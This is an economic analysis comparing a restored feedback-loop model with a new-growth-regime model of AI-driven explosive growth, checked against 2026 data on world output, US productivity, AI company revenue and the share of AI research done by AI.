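If growth stops accelerating for a time, resuming the acceleration doesn't make up for the delay. Suppose growth reaches 3%, at which point the equation gives 61 years until output becomes infinite, and then stays at 3% for 50 years. If growth then starts accelerating again, 61 years still remain, so the pause has delayed the explosion by 50 years.

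Output has risen about 4.5-fold during the pause, however, and on the old curve, an economy of that size grows at 6.8%. If growth jumps to that rate, the explosion is 27 years away, and the pause has delayed it by 16 years instead of 50. The jump doesn't recover all the lost time because the economy is smaller than it would have been without the pause. The economy would catch up fully only if growth rose above the old curve.

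In the equation, growth depends on the size of the economy and on *s*, not on the date, so nothing makes growth return to an earlier schedule. If an economy that would have grown at 6.5% now grows at 3%, *s* has fallen by more than half. AI would have to reverse this fall almost at once to return growth to the curve.

That could happen if *s* fell only because the economy lacked the extra workers it would once have had, and if it could build AI workers quickly. But some of the fall may have come from research getting harder or the shift to services. In that case AI labour might restore only part of the missing growth, and growth would take between 22 and 55 years to reach 30%.

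### A fast new sector compared with the restored loop

For the new-regime view, suppose that a fast sector starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while everything else grows at 3%. Writing *w* for the new sector's share of output, total growth is:

3% + 66% × *w*

The 66% is the difference between the two sectors' continuous growth rates. At first the new sector adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth. Total growth passes 10% after about seven years, when the new sector makes up 11% of the economy. It passes 30% within another three years, when the new sector's share is 41%.

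On the restored-loop path, growth takes about 12 years to rise from 10% to 30%. The table compares the two paths, with years counted from when each passes 10%.

| Years from 10% growth | Growth with the new sector | Growth with the restored loop |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 3.3% | 7.8% |
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 69% | 22% |
| 15 | 69% | 57% |
| 17 | 69% | 154% |

With the new sector, growth rises suddenly and then levels off near 69%, while with the restored loop it rises slowly at first but keeps rising. The loop overtakes the new sector after about 15 and a half years, and its equation reaches infinity less than three years later.

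The two views also differ in how much warning people would get. In the restored loop, growth takes 42 years to rise from 3% to 10%, so people would see decades of unusually fast growth before it became explosive. With the new sector, growth is still 4% about three years before it reaches 10%.

The two views also differ in how large the economy would be when growth reached 30%. In the restored loop, growth depends on the economy's size, so output has to increase about 66-fold for growth to rise from 3% to 30%. With the new sector, total output increases only 2.3-fold during the same rise. If growth reached 30% before the world economy had tripled, the old loop at its historical strength could not explain it.

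The new sector's steady rate might not last long either. Hanson notes that if the next mode doubled output every two years and lasted 20 doublings, more doublings than any economic mode so far has had, it would end after 40 years. With a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, 20 doublings would take less than a year. Physical limits could end growth before anyone could tell whether its rate had levelled off.

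### When the two paths look alike

The comparison gives the restored loop the same strength as in the past, but its strength might be different with AI. If AI workers paid for themselves quickly, *s* could be far larger. A value about seven times the one behind today's 3% growth would raise growth to 20% at once and to 30% three years later. This would still be a restored loop, but for the first few years it would look like a jump to a new regime. Davidson and colleagues' 2026 simulation, which reaches infinity within six years, also runs much faster than the historical loop.

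*B* might also change. Modern estimates of how fast research gets harder imply a *B* of 0.20, and growth would then take 33 years instead of 12 to rise from 10% to 30%. A larger *s* raises growth immediately, while a smaller *B* makes it accelerate more slowly afterwards. An AI economy could have both, in which case growth might jump and then stay nearly constant for years.

A change of regime can be slow. The example of the new sector assumes that the sector doesn't depend on the rest of the economy. If it complemented the old economy as strongly as industry complemented farming in Hanson's CES model, growth would take about 28 years to rise from 10% to 30%, more than twice as long as in the restored loop. If the sector grew much faster, doubling every 2.3 weeks, the rise would take about 11 months even with the same dependence.

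Hanson argues in IEEE Spectrum that machines could take over human jobs quickly. Machines usually take over tasks a few at a time because some are much harder for them than others. But if many jobs need about the same level of ability, a small improvement could let machines do nearly all of those jobs at once. Hanson thought this most likely if the machines were detailed copies of human brains, since they would be about as good as people at most tasks. AI has so far developed differently and is much better at some human tasks than others, which makes a gradual takeover more plausible.

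The two views can overlap considerably. Christiano prefers continuous acceleration to a series of separate modes, but in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* he finds it plausible that an automated part of the economy could double every one to two years. Once this sector made up 10% of the economy, it would add about 5 percentage points to annual growth, rising to about 10 one or two years later. He still thinks the change would probably be too gradual to meet his definition of a "fast takeoff", partly because the automated sector would depend on the rest of the economy.

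The timing depends heavily on whether the new sector doubles every year or every two years. If it doubles every two years, total growth takes about nine and a half years to rise from 10% to 30%, not much less than in the restored loop, and then levels off at about 35%. If the sector takes longer than about 2.3 years to double, total growth never reaches a continuous rate of 30%.

Christiano's example also leaves open whether the automated sector, after the takeover, would keep doubling at the same pace, as in a new regime, or double faster as it grows, as in a feedback loop. Hanson's own account contains such a loop. He expects growth rates to double or quadruple once workers can be made on demand, and he expects those workers to keep getting cheaper as computer prices fall. He adds that a faster-growing economy would put more resources into computers, which would make them improve faster.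 Each improvement would produce more workers and faster growth, as the restored-loop view predicts.

On either view, predicting when growth would rise requires an estimate of when AI will be able to replace human workers. In his 2000 paper, Hanson cited predictions that a desktop computer would match the brain's raw computing power in the mid-2020s. This evidence is separate from his count of doublings. The table compares three possible dates, assuming 3% growth until each date and a new sector that makes up 0.1% of output on that date.

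| AI can replace workers | 30% growth if the loop restarts from 3% | 30% growth if it returns to the old curve | 30% growth with a sector that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2085 | 2047 | 2040 |
| 2045 | 2100 | 2057 | 2055 |
| 2060 | 2115 | 2068 | 2070 |

A 30-year delay in AI postpones 30% growth by 30 years if the loop restarts from 3% growth or a new sector takes over. If growth returns to the old curve, the delay postpones it by only 21 years, because the economy keeps growing in the meantime and a larger economy joins the curve at a higher growth rate.

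## What current data on AI and output show

AI would grow quickly under both the restored-loop view and the new-regime view, so we can't use its fast growth to choose between them. A third possibility is that AI is an ordinary new industry that will slow down while it is still a modest part of the economy, as Hanson says nearly all fast-growing sectors do. The table shows what each possibility would look like.

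| What to watch | Restored loop | New regime | Ordinary new industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI sector's growth rate as it gets larger | Rises | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Spending on AI systems | Rises because output rises | Grows at its own pace, ahead of output | Runs ahead of output, then falls back |
| Research outside AI | Speeds up as AI labour grows | May not change until the sector is large | Changes little |
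| Growth of gross world product (GWP) | Rises with the size of the economy | Stays near 3% for years, then jumps | Stays near 3% |

### World growth and American productivity

World economic growth is still within its usual range. On 4 December 2026 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, projected growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Growth averaged 3.6% from 2010 to 2019.

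An energy shock may be hiding part of AI's effect. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected oil prices to rise by nearly 41% in 2026 and said the AI boom was offsetting the damage, ABC News reported. But a boom can raise output without raising productivity. A new data centre counts as output in the year it is built, even if nobody ever uses it. Hou (2026), in a Chinese-language report for Yicai, writes that the IMF so far sees AI as a boost to demand, and that it remains to be seen whether higher productivity will follow. AI would have to raise productivity either to restore the old feedback loop or to start a new growth regime.

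American figures show the same boom more clearly. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026). Business investment grew at a rate of 12.7%, and investment in computers at 37.4%. But housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% as data centres displaced home building, and chip imports held down total growth.

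Productivity is the better test, because on either view AI must eventually let the economy produce more with the same number of people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for output per hour in American businesses outside farming:

| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
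| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth has recovered from a weak decade to its long-run average. *Q1 2026*, a note on American productivity, puts the recent trend a little higher, at 2.5%. If that lasted, it would rival growth from 1997 to 2005, though not growth in the two decades after the Second World War. Manufacturing productivity rose by only 0.4% in the latest year.

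An effect of the size economists expect would be hard to see in these figures. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively. The top of that range would raise American productivity growth from 2.2% to 2.8%. The Bureau's latest revision to a single quarter was larger, at 0.7 points, from 1.4% to 2.1%.

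People aren't yet using AI in the way either view requires. Fewer than 10% use it every day at work, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised around it, according to the OECD. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Official output figures may miss some of the benefit, because people seem to value chatbots far above what they pay for them. That unmeasured benefit would matter for living standards, but it doesn't provide money for more chips.

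### Revenue and investment

AI companies are growing much faster than the overall economy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But its quarter-over-quarter growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter.

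The slowdown is very weak evidence for the ordinary-industry explanation, because it covers only two quarters of one company's sales. Customers may have switched from a competitor, or a single product may have caused the earlier surge. The two obvious ways of extending the figures also give very different results. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would be nearly five times as large after a year. If the growth rate fell by two thirds every quarter, as it just did, revenue would level off at about $21 billion a quarter.

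If a new growth mode shows its eventual speed while it is still small, as Hanson suggested, that speed should already be visible in the AI sector. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the measures needed:

| Measure | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold a year | 3 months |
| Anthropic's revenue, latest quarter | 47% a quarter | 5 months |
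| Computation used to train AI models, since 2010 | 4- to 5-fold a year | 5 to 6 months |
| World stock of AI chips | 3.3-fold a year | 7 months |
| Revenue of AI companies generally | About 3-fold a year | 8 months |
| American investment in computers, latest quarter | 37.4% a year | 2.2 years |
| American investment in software, latest quarter | 9.6% a year | 7.6 years |
| World output, 2026 | 3.2% a year | 22 years |

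The candidate sectors have doubling times ranging from three months to nearly eight years, so Hanson's suggestion gives no usable forecast until someone can say which of them is the new sector. A sector that doubled every seven months would bring explosive growth if it took over the economy, but one that grew at the rate of software investment would not.

The restored-loop view also requires output to pay for AI labour, which is partly happening. Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter was $567 million, or about 3% of revenue, so customers nearly covered its operating costs. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the company has agreed to $895.4 billion of purchases and leases. That is about 13 years of revenue at the latest rate, and it excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated payments for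 computing.

Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies generally pay for most of their spending with investors' money instead of revenue. Chan and colleagues note that the leading companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. So for now, investors pay for most AI labour because they expect future output. In the old loop, farmers couldn't feed children with future harvests. This funding lets the AI workforce grow much faster than the economy, but it can stop suddenly. Hou reports that the IMF sees a reassessment of AI's profitability as one of the risks, because it could sharply reduce investment.

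Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion is about 0.06% of the roughly $120 trillion world economy. This share overstates the company's own contribution to output, because much of the revenue goes to computing suppliers, and it excludes every other AI company.

### How far AI has automated its own research

The strongest signs of a feedback loop come from inside the AI companies. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

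Both figures are the company's own, and neither measures speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. People also use AI in the work they still supervise closely, so the real gain could be larger.

Attempts to measure the speed-up directly give a wide range, as Cunningham and colleagues show:

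- In a survey by the research organisation METR, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model gives a self-reported gain of roughly four times.
- The number of lines of code that each Anthropic engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

Lines of code are a poor measure of progress because AI makes it easy to write more of them. People can also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. All three figures suggest a real gain, but they don't establish its size.

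It is less clear whether AI itself is improving faster. Researchers usually track how much less computation it takes each year to reach a given level of ability. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of a threefold improvement a year, a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold and a 2026 estimate of tenfold. The 2024 estimate covers only the first stage of training, while the later ones cover the whole process, so the rise isn't clear evidence of acceleration. Estimates of the computation used to train models since 2024 are also uncertain, which makes recent efficiency gains hard to calculate.

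Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether the loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. In their calibration, a year in which algorithms become three times as efficient adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate from engineers' reports that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, seven points raise research effort less than twofold, and the loop fades.

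The 15% threshold assumes that a 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2% to 1.9% for three areas of AI research. Using those values would narrow the gap by lowering the threshold to between 8% and 13%, and at 1.9% the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, each unit of it has achieved less than their estimate implies, and the threshold should be higher.

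They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues agree, though some of them work for Anthropic and OpenAI. The evidence also covers only AI research, whereas the restored-loop view depends on AI labour speeding up research across the economy. American productivity shows no sign of that yet.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus proposed a more systematic way to look for an approaching explosion in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). The tests depend mainly on whether computers and other capital can easily replace labour. When machines get cheaper, firms buy more of them, but total spending on machines rises relative to wages only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1:

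growth of spending on machines relative to wages = (elasticity − 1) × rate at which machines get cheaper relative to labour

If machines get 10% cheaper each year, spending on them relative to wages rises by about 5% a year when the elasticity is 1.5 and falls by about 5% a year when it is 0.5. In the second case, machines become a smaller part of the economy as they improve. A lasting rise in capital's share of income is therefore an early sign that growth from capital might not run out. Nordhaus also looked for faster growth in productivity and wages, and for a shift of investment towards information technology.

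Most of the tests failed on the data available then. Capital's share was rising, as was the share of information technology in the capital stock, but so slowly that Nordhaus put any singularity about a century away or more. Rough versions of four tests can be applied to the American figures for the third quarter of 2026:

| Sign of an approaching explosion | Latest figure | Present? |
|---|---|---|
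| Labour's share of income falls | 53.0%, the lowest since records began in 1947 | Yes |
| Investment shifts to information technology | Computers up 37.4%, software up 9.6%, all business investment up 12.7% | Partly |
| Productivity growth rises above its past range | 2.2% a year since late 2019, equal to the long-run average | No |
| Wage growth speeds up | Hourly pay up 1.0% over the year after inflation | No |

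The pattern is much the same as in 2021. The most striking result is the record low in labour's share, but that share began falling long before modern AI, and economists have blamed trade, market power and weaker unions as well as machines. The decline is also slow. Over the latest year, output per hour grew about 1.1 percentage points faster than real pay. If labour's share shrank by 1.1% a year, it would take nearly 70 years to fall from 53% to 25%, the level at which growth begins to accelerate in Davidson's model of partial automation. This estimate is rough because energy prices have pushed up the consumer prices used to measure real pay.

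Nordhaus's tests can also give a warning too late, because a fast-growing sector barely affects these figures while it is small. The tests also can't distinguish between the two views, since capital's share of income would rise whether AI restored the old feedback loop or started a new growth regime.

### When the figures could tell the explanations apart

Anthropic's twelvefold growth added the equivalent of only about 0.05 percentage points to world output growth over the year, even if none of its revenue replaced other spending. All three explanations therefore predict world growth near 3% for 2026.

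That will soon change if the sector keeps growing at this pace. If revenue equal to 0.06% of world output tripled every year, the typical rate for AI companies, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 1 point in the third and 3 points in the fourth, roughly doubling the growth rate. So by about 2030, either AI revenue growth will have slowed sharply or world growth will have risen above its past range. A slowdown would support the ordinary-industry explanation, although a shortage of chips or electricity could also slow revenue growth temporarily.

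Distinguishing a restored loop from a new regime would take longer, because it depends on whether the AI sector's growth rate rises or holds steady over several years, after allowing for investors' money, which can temporarily produce either pattern. Research outside AI could provide an earlier answer. American research productivity has fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s. A lasting reversal of that decline in fields such as medicine and farming, while AI was still a small part of the economy, would be hard to explain unless AI labour was already restoring the link between the number of workers and the supply of ideas.
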